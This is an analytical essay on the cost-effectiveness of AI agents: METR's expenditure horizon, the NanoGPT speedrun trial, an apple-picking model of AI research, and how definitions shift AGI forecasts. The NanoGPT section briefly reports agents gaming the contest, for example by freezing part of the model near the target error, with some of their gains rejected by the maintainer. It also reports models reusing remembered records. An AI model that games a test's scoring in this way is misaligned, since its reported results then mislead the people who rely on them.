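The 3 percent figure leaves out failed runs, which a buyer also has to pay for. If half the runs fail and each costs as much as a success, the cost per successful task is 6 percent of the human price. If each failure costs three times as much as a success, because agents get stuck and use up their budgets, it is 12 percent. Successful runs also tend to be on easier tasks, so the figure may not apply to the hardest tasks an agent can do, which are the ones Ord is concerned with.

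Neither ratio includes human review, because METR's tasks are scored automatically. Suppose a two-hour task costs $240 by hand and a successful agent run costs 3 percent of that, or $7.20. If half the runs fail and failed runs cost the same, each success requires $14.40 of runs. If an engineer also spends 15 minutes checking each run, review adds $60 per success, or 25 percent of the human price. The total is then 31 percent, so the agent would cost about a third as much as the engineer instead of less than a thirtieth.

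Redwood's figure is a good reason to doubt that agents in general already cost as much as people. It is weaker evidence against Ord's concern that costs are rising at the longest horizons, since an agent can be cheap on average and still become more expensive each year on the longest tasks it can complete. Settling Ord's concern would require the full cost per success, including failed attempts, for many models at several task lengths. METR's later work on the expenditure horizon compares people and agents across a range of budgets.

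### Impossible tasks and uncounted value

Cost per success is undefined when *R* is zero, so a system that is far from completing a task gets the same result as one that is just short of it. Adding a human expert, as Erol and colleagues do, makes the frontier finite, but it then stays at the expert's fee until a model can do the work for less. Four of their six datasets contained at least one problem that none of the ten models solved.

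Rare successes cause a similar problem. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time has a 66 percent chance of failing all eight attempts in a test. The evaluator would report that no amount of money could buy a success, even though a success takes 20 attempts on average. This is a serious weakness for anyone who wants early warning of new abilities, but it matters little to a firm that needs the work done today. Reporting the success rate with the cost helps, because it shows whether a high cost comes from expensive attempts or frequent failures.

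The ratio also counts every success equally, whatever its value. Suppose a firm has 80 routine tasks worth $5 each and 20 difficult ones worth $200 each. One AI completes only the routine tasks, at $1 each. Another completes the routine tasks at the same cost and the difficult ones at $30 each, so its average cost per success is $6.80. The first AI looks nearly seven times as good by this measure, but it earns the firm $320 after costs, while the second earns $3,720.

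OpenAI tries to address this with its first question, whether the work matters, but leaves each firm to decide what counts. Erol and colleagues suggest replacing pass or fail with a score for how useful each result is, then calculating the cost per unit of usefulness. Someone would still have to assign the scores. A firm can work out the cost of an AI's work from invoices and timesheets, but it may not learn for years whether a contract clause prevented a lawsuit or a piece of research produced anything useful.

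## METR's expenditure horizon: the budget at which people become the better buy

Cost per successful task suits work that is either done or not done, but much research and engineering can always be improved further. An engineer who makes a program 2 percent faster could try for 3 percent, so a buyer wants to know how much improvement a given sum will pay for. On tasks like this, agents often do better when the budget is small and people do better when it is large. The result of a comparison can therefore depend on which budget or target is chosen. In July 2026, METR proposed reporting the budget at which people overtake the agent, which it calls the expenditure horizon.

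### Where the two curves cross

An agent's expenditure horizon on a task is the largest budget at which its result is at least as good as a person's for the same money. Let s_A(x) and s_H(x) be the score curves of the agent and the person, meaning the score each reaches after spending x dollars. Then

expenditure horizon = the largest x for which s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x).

Suppose engineers make a program 1 percent faster for every $2,500 of their time, while an agent makes it 2 percent faster for $1,000 and then finds no further improvements. The engineers would gain only 0.4 percent for $1,000, but they reach 2 percent at $5,000 and pull ahead after that, so the agent's horizon is $5,000. The horizon would be the same if the agent had needed $4,000 to reach 2 percent. Once an agent stops finding improvements, its horizon depends on the size of the speedup and hardly at all on its cost.

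Unlike METR's pass-or-fail time horizon, the expenditure horizon takes into account the size of the improvement, so evaluators need fewer runs to tell two models apart. It also measures tokens, labour and experiment compute in one unit.

### The NanoGPT trial

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers compete to train a small language model to a set prediction error as quickly as possible on eight graphics processors (GPUs). They can change almost anything else about the training. Between May 2024 and April 2026 they set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to less than two. Most of the later records were small, steady gains, which makes the human curve easier to estimate than if progress came from rare breakthroughs. The contest also has some connection to commercial AI research, since several AI developers adopted Muon, a training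 method that began there.

To estimate the human curve, METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. By their account, the six records took about 142 hours of work and cut training time by a combined 9.8 percent, or about 14 hours of work for each 1 percent saved. Most of those hours went into ideas that failed. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the hours behind every record from the code and the contributors' discussions. Its estimates came to 10 hours per 1 percent, but they were too low for the six records from the interviews, so METR multiplied the estimates by 1.58. This gave about 16 hours per 1 percent, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500.

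Six models then worked alone, starting from record 78, a training time of about 86 seconds set in March 2026. Each could spend up to $10,000 on tokens and GPUs over five days.

Training times vary slightly from run to run, so an agent that tries enough variants will find one that looks faster by luck. GPT-5.5 tried about 650. If measured times varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.3 percent, the luckiest of 650 equally fast variants would appear about 0.9 percent faster than it was. METR therefore ran every apparent improvement at least 40 more times. The gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared, which put their horizons at $0. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, making the program about 1.5 percent faster than the starting point, and GPT-5.5 gained about 1 percent. At METR's assumed wage, $3,300 pays for 22 hours of a contributor's work.

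Some of these gains would be useless outside the test. The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the changes and would have accepted about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50 percent of GPT-5.5's. One rejected trick froze part of the model being trained once its error came within about 0.001 of the target. The maintainer's favourite change was GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that feeds data to the GPUs, which GPT-5.5 came up with by studying its own timing logs. The acceptable changes give a speedup of roughly 0.9 percent for Opus 4.8 and 0.5 percent for GPT-5.5, which people could match for about $2,250 and $1,250 respectively.

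### Why experiments cost more than tokens

GPU time for experiments made up about 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs. Testing each change required retraining the model, and noise in the results meant repeating promising trials. METR also gave each agent constant access to 32 GPUs, which reduced waiting, but METR thinks the agents used many of the experiments inefficiently.

The two contributors mostly worked on one GPU at a time, and each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records. One of them said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." METR left computing costs out of the human curve. Including them would add about 5 to 14 percent to the labour cost of an average record, too little to change the comparison much.

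A better harness could make the agents considerably cheaper. METR expects this to have little effect on their horizons, for the same reason that the agents with $1,000 and $4,000 bills in the example both have a horizon of $5,000.

### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, offer an explanation of why agents level off while people keep improving. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. A person can reach every apple. A robot picks faster for the same money but reaches only the lower ones. If the robot can reach a share λ of the apples, then

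share of apples left = λe^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H·x_H).

Here x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and on the robot, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds apples still on the tree. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can pick.

Suppose the robot can reach 30 percent of the apples, and its rate is 1 per $1,000, compared with 0.1 for people. The table shows the share picked at three budgets. In the last column, the buyer splits the money in the best way for this example, spending the first $1,350 on the robot and the rest on people.

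| Budget | Robot alone | People alone | Robot first, then people |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 19% | 10% | 19% |
| $3,430 | 29% | 29% | 37% |
| $10,000 | 30% | 63% | 67% |

The robot's expenditure horizon is about $3,430. The model also shows why running an agent twice doesn't double the gain. The robot picks 29.8 percent of the apples for the first $5,000 but only another 0.2 percentage points for the next $5,000, because almost all the low apples are gone.

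For the same reason, the horizon depends on who has already worked on the problem. After that first $5,000 of robot work, people would do better with any further sum, so a second robot of the same height would have a horizon of zero. Earlier work by people doesn't shorten the horizon, because they pick high and low apples alike and leave the proportion of low ones unchanged. AI had already produced at least one of the records before number 78, so METR's horizons are probably shorter than they would be on a program that only people had improved.

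Cunningham and Shetty roughly estimate what agents could add to a well-optimised problem in March 2026, putting it at about a week of professional work in one part of their note and around a month in another. At $150 an hour, even a week is worth $6,000, more than any horizon in the NanoGPT trial.

Agents don't always level off as neatly as the robot. In *Infrathon* (2026), a benchmark in which agents speed up AI infrastructure, many runs had nearly reached their final scores by halfway through the time allowed. Among runs that had made progress by then, the median gain in the second half was 3 percent, but 33 runs gained more than 10 percent. An evaluator who stops early could mistake a pause for a limit and report too short a horizon.

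The model represents a better agent as a taller robot, which can reach more apples. Each new generation quickly picks the apples newly within its reach, and progress then returns to the human pace until the next release. The NanoGPT figures are a poor guide to what agents can do now. The Decoder points out that METR did not test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, which all came out at about the time of the trial. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that, in a similar contest to train an image classifier quickly, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly shortened the training schedule, while Fable introduced new ideas.

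### What the buyer saves

A buyer who spends exactly the expenditure horizon on an agent saves nothing, because people would have delivered the same improvement for the same money. METR therefore also defines a cost saving, which is the most a buyer can save by using the agent instead of people for the same result:

cost saving = the maximum over x of (human cost of reaching s_A(x)) − x.

In the apple example, the robot has picked 22 percent of the apples by the time it has cost $1,350. Paying people to pick that many would have cost about $2,510, so the robot saves $1,160, which is about a third of the horizon. Past this point, each extra dollar pays for more picking by people than by the robot.

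The saving is close to the horizon when an agent makes all its gains after spending very little. If people charge $5,000 to make a program 2 percent faster, an agent that does it for $100 saves $4,900. An agent that spends $4,000 to get the same result saves only $1,000, although both have a horizon of $5,000. A cheaper harness would therefore clearly increase the cost saving even if it didn't change the horizon. METR agrees that the saving better reflects an agent's economic value, but prefers the horizon because it is easier to describe and to estimate from noisy data.

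### How much rests on two interviews

The weakest part of the trial is the figure of $2,500. The AI judge's estimates add little support, because METR rescaled them to fit the interviews, and even on those six records the two sources agreed poorly. The judge estimated about seven hours for a small change that its contributor said had taken 40. The figure also leaves out most of the thinking behind the records. One contributor reported about 500 hours of background thinking and discussion over the year. Spread over his 18 records, that is 28 hours each, more than the 24 hours the six records took on average.

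METR recalculated the two best models' horizons under other assumptions:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR gives two reasons for trusting the method anyway. It expects the models to keep their relative positions when the human cost changes, and an agent's improvement at the crossing point to change less than the horizon does. The table supports both expectations only for higher human costs. Dividing each horizon by the assumed cost gives the improvement at the crossing point. For Opus 4.8, this is 1.32 percent at the middle assumption and 1.44 percent at the highest, although the horizon more than quadruples. At the lowest assumption it is only 0.12 percent, and GPT-5.5 moves into first place.

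METR thinks it has probably underestimated the human effort, so the favourable half of the table is more likely to be correct. But the $14,400 horizon is above the $10,000 spending limit, so it is correct only if Opus 4.8 would have found nothing more with the extra money.

METR's broader conclusion, that these models working alone had made little difference on this problem, depends less on the wage and the hours. METR estimates that people put about $250,000 of labour into the speedrun, and the longest horizon is 1.3 percent of that. If human work cost four times METR's estimate, the total would be $1 million and the longest horizon would still be only 1.4 percent of it.

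### Training on the same problem

METR first had agents start from record 12, set in November 2024, but then decided not to use those results as evidence. Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and used ideas from later records. GPT-5.5 made very similar changes without mentioning their source. By contrast, when METR asked the models about records after number 78, none of them could name any.

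An old starting point lets a model copy solutions it saw in training, but a recent one may already include other agents' work. Checking for remembered records also doesn't rule out that a company had its model practise on the speedrun during training, and OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed whether they did. METR is inconsistent about the effect this would have, writing in one passage that it would make the measured horizon too short and in another that it would exaggerate gains. Exaggerated gains seem more likely, since practice on a problem would help a model most with that problem. Measuring horizons on several hard problems, as METR recommends, would make such practice easier to detect.

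### People and agents together

The trial did not cover the use of agents as assistants, which is how most researchers use them. If people always chose well when to use an agent, a person and an agent together would do at least as well as either alone at every budget. But they don't always, and METR's earlier research found a case in which AI assistance slowed people down.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of one way to measure joint work by people and AI. METR randomly assigned people either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of their own working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, which is 1.8 times as fast. The comparison is in human hours, so it doesn't show which pairing was cheaper. At $150 an hour, the 3.6 hours saved are worth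 $540, so Fable 5 would be the better buy only if it added less than that to the cost of tokens and experiments.

That condition can fail, because heavy use of agents is expensive. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October 2026 at list prices, twice the pay for an eight-hour day at METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour. OpenAI's cost may be lower than its list prices, and its researchers presumably earn more than METR's assumed wage.

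The best division of work may also be more complicated than having the agent go first. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) simulated software teams in which agents wrote new features and looked for bugs, while people spent about nine-tenths of their coding time fixing the bugs. Teams with capable agents were cheaper than all-human teams in almost every scenario, but at realistic speeds of development most of the money still went to people. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions about how many bugs agents introduce and how much supervision they need.

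A study of a whole company suggests a much larger effect than the NanoGPT trial did. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The result is still compatible with short horizons in July, because Anthropic's staff use newer models, some of them unreleased, on many kinds of problem.

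### When agents win at every budget

The expenditure horizon exists only if people eventually overtake the agent. As agents improve, the two curves may run almost parallel, so small errors can change the horizon a lot. Suppose an agent gains 2 percent for almost nothing and then 1 percent for every $2,600, while people gain 1 percent for every $2,500. The curves cross at $130,000. If the agent's later gains cost $2,700 instead, the curves cross at $67,500, so a 4 percent increase in that cost nearly halves the horizon.

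If the agent's later gains cost less than $2,500, people never catch up, so there is no finite horizon. METR notes that if this happened throughout AI research, it would meet many definitions of automated AI research and development. The horizon could not show whether one such agent was better than another, or whether agents were still improving.

METR points out that the ratio of human to agent cost at a fixed score would still work. If people reach a 5 percent speedup for $12,500 and an agent does so for $5,000, the ratio is 2.5. A later agent that needs only $1,000 has a ratio of 12.5. The evaluator has to report the chosen score because the ratio can vary with the score. In the apple example, the robot costs about half as much as people when picking 19 percent of the apples, but is no cheaper at 29 percent.

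## Forecast questions: how the definition moves the date

METR's expenditure horizon no longer has a value once agents beat people at every budget. Forecasters have long asked when something like that will happen across all work, under names such as "AGI" and "human-level AI". Their answers range from this year to the end of the century. Part of the spread comes from disagreement about how fast AI will improve, but a good deal comes from the questions, which set different written conditions for the milestone.

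### Every task and every occupation

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 for AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. They asked 1,714 of them about high-level machine intelligence, which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked 774 about full automation of labour, which exists when "machines could be built" to do any occupation's work better and more cheaply than people. In both questions, they told respondents to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

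The combined forecast gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation by 2116. Taken literally, these answers are inconsistent, because it is hard to name an occupation that machines couldn't do if they can do every task better and more cheaply. Yet AI Impacts has found a gap of more than 50 years between the two dates in all four of its surveys. The 2016 figures below come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and the 2024 figures come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio.

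| Survey year | Even odds of high-level machine intelligence | Even odds of full automation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, so the respondents had not seen GPT-5 or any later model. About 10 percent of the invited researchers replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio says the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues AI Impacts drew its names from.

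Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap but suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. This difference seems too small to explain a 69-year gap, unless many respondents thought a serious disruption likely. Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they thought of occupations but not when they thought of tasks. There is some evidence against this in the answers to another question, which asked which occupation would be among the last to be automated. The most common answers were computer and mathematical jobs (91 responses), the sciences (77) and healthcare practitioners (56).

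A more plausible cause is that respondents saw the automation question after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers. Someone who has just imagined a machine replacing a surgeon may think of obstacles they would overlook when asked about "every task". Some respondents may also have predicted adoption despite the instruction, since people usually call a job automated only when machines are doing it.

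The forecast also depends on how the question is asked. Half the respondents gave probabilities for set years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and the other half gave years for set probabilities. Both groups saw the same definition of high-level machine intelligence, but the first group's answers put even odds 34 years away and the second group's put them 17 years away. Grace and colleagues couldn't tell which format is more accurate, so they weighted them equally. The 2116 date for full automation is even less certain. In 2023, respondents who were given set years usually weren't asked about any year after 2073, so the date relies partly on the shape of the curve that the researchers fitted to each person's answers.

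Asking the same people about two thresholds is a cleaner test of how the definition affects the date. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, did this with people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent gave a 50 percent chance that within 25 years AI would be able to do 90 percent of the tasks people are paid to do, and the same chance that it would be able to do 99 percent within 50 years. Raising the threshold from 90 to 99 percent therefore doubled the forecast time. A condition that requires "every task" is stricter still, because a single task that AI can't do is enough to leave it unmet.

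### A panel of forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that used a much more detailed condition. To count as AGI, an AI system must be commercially available and cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. It must also outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system that met this standard in law and accounting but not in architecture would not count, and neither would a model that a company kept for its own staff.

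The institute's panel includes AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with unusually good records at predicting events. The median expert's date is 2050 and the median superforecaster's is 2047, but both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. Each group gave that a median probability of 80 percent. Without the assumption, the probability of AGI reaches 50 percent when the conditional probability reaches 62.5 percent, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The experts' conditional probability is 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065, so a straight line between them reaches 62.5 percent in about 2057 or 2058. That is seven or eight years later than a headline of "AGI by 2050" would suggest, though the estimate is only approximate because it combines medians that may come from different people.

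The panel also forecast AGI only indirectly, by predicting whether more than half of its members would agree that AGI exists, so the outcome depends partly on their future opinions. Questions of this type are easy to misreport. The institute corrected its account of an earlier result in response to comments on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the panel's launch post. The average expert had thought that 23 percent of panellists would choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress by 2030, but the report had presented this as a 23 percent probability of rapid progress. If everyone were certain that exactly 23 percent would choose "rapid", the probability of a majority choosing it would be zero.

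AI Impacts' condition is harder to meet than the institute's in most ways. It includes physical work, allows no exceptions and requires machines to be cheaper than people, while the institute lets them cost five times as much. The institute's condition is stricter in that it sets a 90th-percentile standard and requires the system to be on sale, while AI Impacts requires only feasibility. Yet AI Impacts' respondents gave the earlier date, 2042, even though they answered 16 months before the panel met, when AI was considerably weaker. The definition therefore explains only part of the difference between surveys. Who answers and how they are asked can matter more, so comparing dates from different groups is a poor way to measure how far apart two definitions are.

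### Lists of tests

Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, runs two questions that use lists of tests instead of phrases such as "every occupation". Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* gives the original terms for what the site now calls "weakly general" AI. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces most of the terms for the "first general" AI. Both questions require a single unified system to meet four criteria.

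| Question | Criterion | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award | Probably met |
| Weakly general | Score 90% on a hard version of the Winograd schemas, which test what a pronoun refers to | Very probably met |
| Weakly general | Reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics from pictures of the pages | Met |
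| Weakly general | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | No accepted demonstration |
| First general | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, and judges who try to expose the machine | No known pass |
| First general | Assemble a detailed model car, or something equivalent, from written instructions | No known pass |
| First general | Average 90% on a set of exam questions from many academic subjects | Very probably met |
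| First general | Solve 90% of the APPS programming problems at the first attempt | Probably met |

The evidence that a model can pass the Turing test is the GPT-4.5 result that Chen and colleagues cited, in which judges usually took the model for the human. Those conversations lasted five minutes, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?*. The result is reasonable evidence that a model could pass the easier test, though Loebner judges used to ask the chatbots trick questions. It is little evidence that a model could pass a two-hour examination by people trying to unmask it.

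The mathematics criterion can safely be counted as met, since models have performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. The academic exam and the programming problems are also easier than much of what leading models now do. However, the Longterm Wiki page that gives the programming criterion copies a forum post and may not match the question's current wording. Building the car requires a robot as well as a model, and is probably the largest obstacle left in the "first general" question.

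In February 2026, Wharton professor Ethan Mollick said that models had met every "weakly general" criterion except the Atari game, Montezuma's Revenge, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-3 with meeting the Winograd schema criterion, which is doubtful because the question requires a robust version of that test. But later models are far stronger, so his conclusion probably holds. GPT-6 Astra's success at the ARC-AGI-3 games suggests that models could also meet the Atari criterion, but doesn't prove it. Those games wait for each move, while Montezuma's Revenge runs in real time and the player has to work from the picture on the screen.

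On 26 October 2026, the community's median forecast for weakly general AI was 3 September 2027, and the middle half of the forecast ran from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029. The lower end of that range had already passed. Because the question takes its date from the first public description of a qualifying system, forecasters gave about a one-in-four chance that such a system already existed. For the first general AI, the median was 8 November 2030, and the middle half ran from March 2028 to October 2036.

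The two median forecasts have moved in opposite directions since August 2025. The median for the easier milestone, on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), was 19 April 2027 and is now more than four months later. The median for the harder one, on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), was July 2032 and is now about 20 months earlier. Forecasters once expected the easier milestone in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*.

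The forecast date for weakly general AI has moved later since August 2025, probably because it now depends on one old video game and not because AI has moved further from weak generality. No company needs to master the game to sell a product, so the date partly depends on when somebody bothers to arrange a proper trial. Few people who doubt that Astra is generally intelligent would change their minds if it explored the game's last room.

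Questions that rely on fixed tests can also change or be disputed. The original "weakly general" question allowed fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data. Metaculus later dropped this limit, which outsiders could hardly have checked. An older version of the other question, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* mirrors, required 75 percent in every academic subject as well as the 90 percent average. Forecasts made years apart under the same title may therefore refer to different conditions. The requirement for a unified system is also open to interpretation. It rules out a collection of specialised programs, but Astra played ARC-AGI-3 partly by writing its own programs. For the "weakly general" question, a vote by the question's author and two AI experts would settle any dispute.

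The lists are still useful despite these faults, because forecasters can check most of the condition against published results, which nobody can do with "every task". But passing is weaker evidence of general ability than it seemed in 2020, because developers have since had years to improve on these kinds of test. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gives a 76 percent chance that the system that satisfies the harder list still won't deserve to be called AGI. This figure deserves little weight, because the market is tiny, uses play money and will be settled by its creator's personal judgement.

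### Possible, cheaper and adopted

A date for human-level AI can mean when AI is able to do the work regardless of cost, when it does the work for less than people charge, or when people have widely handed the work over to it. Forecast questions differ in which of these they require.

| Question | Stage | What settles it | Date for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | Possible at any cost | A demonstration or the developer's credible claim | September 2027 |
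| First general AI (Metaculus) | Possible at any cost | Demonstrations and test scores | November 2030 |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | Possible at up to five times the human cost, and on sale | A majority of the panel | 2050, if before 2100 |
| High-level machine intelligence (AI Impacts) | Cheaper than people | No stated procedure | 2042 |
| Full automation of labour (AI Impacts) | Cheaper than people | No stated procedure | 2098 |

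None of the five questions requires adoption, but the panel has others that do. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes one about when self-driving cars will account for 20 percent of American ride-hailing trips. By contrast, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) mentions tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. That date is for when the automation becomes possible, whether or not anyone has adopted it.

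The time between AI first matching a person at a job and doing it for less depends on the starting price and how fast it falls. Suppose a person does a job for $100 and the first AI to do it equally well costs $1,000. If the price falls fivefold a year, the low end of the range that Gundlach and colleagues found for benchmarks, it reaches the institute's limit of $500 in about five months and the person's price of $100 in 17 months. If it falls 40 percent a year, as Zhu estimated for tokens, it reaches $500 in 16 months and $100 in four and a half years. These delays are short compared with the disagreements between surveys. But the institute counts only the cost of running the model, so a buyer who also pays for review would wait longer to save money.

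Adoption adds delays that have little to do with the model, such as licensing rules, contracts and customers' trust. If a tenth of the remaining firms switched to a cheaper AI each year, it would take more than six years for half to switch. A forecaster who waits for widespread use may therefore date human-level ability too late. But adoption can also come before human-level ability. A firm may replace a good human translator with a worse machine because the machine costs a fiftieth as much and the customers don't mind. Inferring human-level ability from widespread use would then put the date too early.

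The dates in the table depend on more than the stage. The two AI Impacts questions are at the same stage, but their dates are 56 years apart. Both Metaculus questions accept any cost, and harder tests, including the robot, account for the three years between their dates. A forecast therefore has to specify the range of work and the standard of quality as well as the stage.

### Early evidence and clear evidence

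The argument for forecasting cognitive milestones is that evidence arrives quickly. Evaluators can test a model's memory or reasoning in the week it comes out, regardless of what employers and regulators later decide. A government that needs years to prepare for AI able to do most office work can't wait for its effects to appear in payroll figures. Precise tests also let forecasters find their mistakes early enough to learn from them. For example, the panel's median forecast for the best 80 percent time horizon on METR's software tasks at the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. METR posted a result of 3.1 hours on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

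People can agree about test scores and still disagree about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out that someone may expect AGI late without expecting slow progress on benchmarks, because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to it. It gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median date was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. In the survey Epoch AI examined, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as accurately as the other respondents. Another year of scores may therefore not reduce the disagreement about dates.

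Broader cognitive definitions cover more than a list of tests, but they make it unclear whether the event has happened. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AI that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3 percent thought such AI already existed, 24.3 percent expected it within two years and 3.9 percent thought it impossible. The sample is small, but in a sample of any size, if about a fifth of experts think the event has happened and most of the others think it is still to come, they can't agree on whether a forecast of its date was right. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* (2026) declares AGI reached because Astra meets a definition the consultancy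 had published 13 months earlier. That is consistent, but it will convince only people who accept Forrester's definition.

Economic milestones are closer to what most people want to know, which is whether AI will change their work and income. The clearest ones also rely on counts kept for other reasons, such as a ride-hailing company's count of its trips. A developer can't raise that count by training a model on questions like those in a benchmark. But economic milestones can come years after AI is able to do the work. If self-driving cars made 1 percent of trips and that share doubled every year, it would take more than four years to reach 20 percent, even though the cars were capable of the work from the start.

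An economic definition doesn't guarantee a clear result either. Full automation of labour is about wages and occupations, but it requires only that machines "could be built" to do each job. It might therefore happen before anyone builds them, and payroll and price data wouldn't show that it had.

Forecasters can get both early and clear evidence by asking about all three stages of one kind of work. For tax returns, they could ask when accountants in a blind comparison will judge an AI's returns at least as good as a professional's, when such a return, including the cost of checking it, will cost less than the professional's fee, and when AI will prepare half of all returns this way. Each question has a specific source of evidence, and the first answer would probably be available years before the last. If the AI's returns were judged at least as good in 2027 but still made up only 5 percent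 of all returns in 2032, the price in between would show whether cost was the obstacle.

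## Whether the scores measure what they claim

A forecast question that relies on test results is only as good as the tests. One way to check the tests is to see whether their results agree for the same model. Within about two months of its release in February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had results on four measures with very different tasks and rules.

### Four results for Claude Opus 4.6

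| Measure | Result | Human time per task | What counts as success | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | About 12 hours | From seconds to more than a day | Passing an automatic check half the time | Ample tokens |
| APEX-Agents | 29.8% | 1.8 hours on average | Meeting every item on a checklist | One attempt, no web search |
| Remote Labor Index | 4.17% | 11.5 hours (median) | Work a client would accept, at least as good as a freelancer's | Anthropic's Claude Cowork harness |
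| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.50% | 7.4 minutes (median attempt) | Finishing levels in few moves | Private reasoning lost after each move |

The units differ, but METR's curve allows a rough comparison. With the steepness from the earlier example (a β of 0.6), a 12-hour horizon implies 84 percent success on 1.8-hour tasks and 51 percent on 11.5-hour tasks. Opus 4.6 scored 30 percent on APEX-Agents and 4 percent on the Remote Labor Index. Even a five-hour horizon, the low end of METR's interval, would imply 71 and 33 percent. Sampling error in the other two benchmarks can't explain the gap either, since their 95 percent intervals are roughly 26 to 34 percent for APEX-Agents and 2 to 8 percent for the Remote Labor Index.

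The Remote Labor Index consists largely of design, 3D and audio work, which probably explains most of the low score. Opus 4.6 was much stronger on office documents. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.6 Takes Lead in Agentic Real-World Knowledge Tasks* (2026) put it nearly 150 rating points ahead of GPT-5.2 on GDPval-AA, which means it would win about 70 percent of direct comparisons. METR found that horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, which also supports this explanation.

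Task choice is a weaker explanation for APEX-Agents, which also consists of office work. Its standard of success is unusually strict. According to Epoch AI's *APEX-Agents*, each task has one to ten requirements, about four on average, and an agent passes only if it meets them all. If an agent had a 74 percent chance of meeting each of four requirements, independently, it would pass 0.74⁴, or 30 percent, of the tasks. But the failures may be concentrated in certain tasks. An agent that passed 30 percent of tasks could have met as few as 30 percent of all requirements, if it met none on the tasks it failed, or as many as 82 percent, if it missed only one on each. Mercor, the company behind the benchmark, therefore also publishes a mean score, the average share of requirements met, which its page *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* describes as the main basis for its ranking.

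METR's standard is lenient by comparison. At an 80 percent success rate, Opus 4.6's horizon would probably be two to three hours, based on the usual ratio between the 50 and 80 percent horizons. Scores also depend on who or what grades the work. A language model grades APEX-Agents, and an automated judge overstated acceptance more than twofold on the Remote Labor Index. In September, Mercor (2026) revised APEX-Agents to stop rewarding noncommittal answers, which suggests that some earlier passes were too generous.

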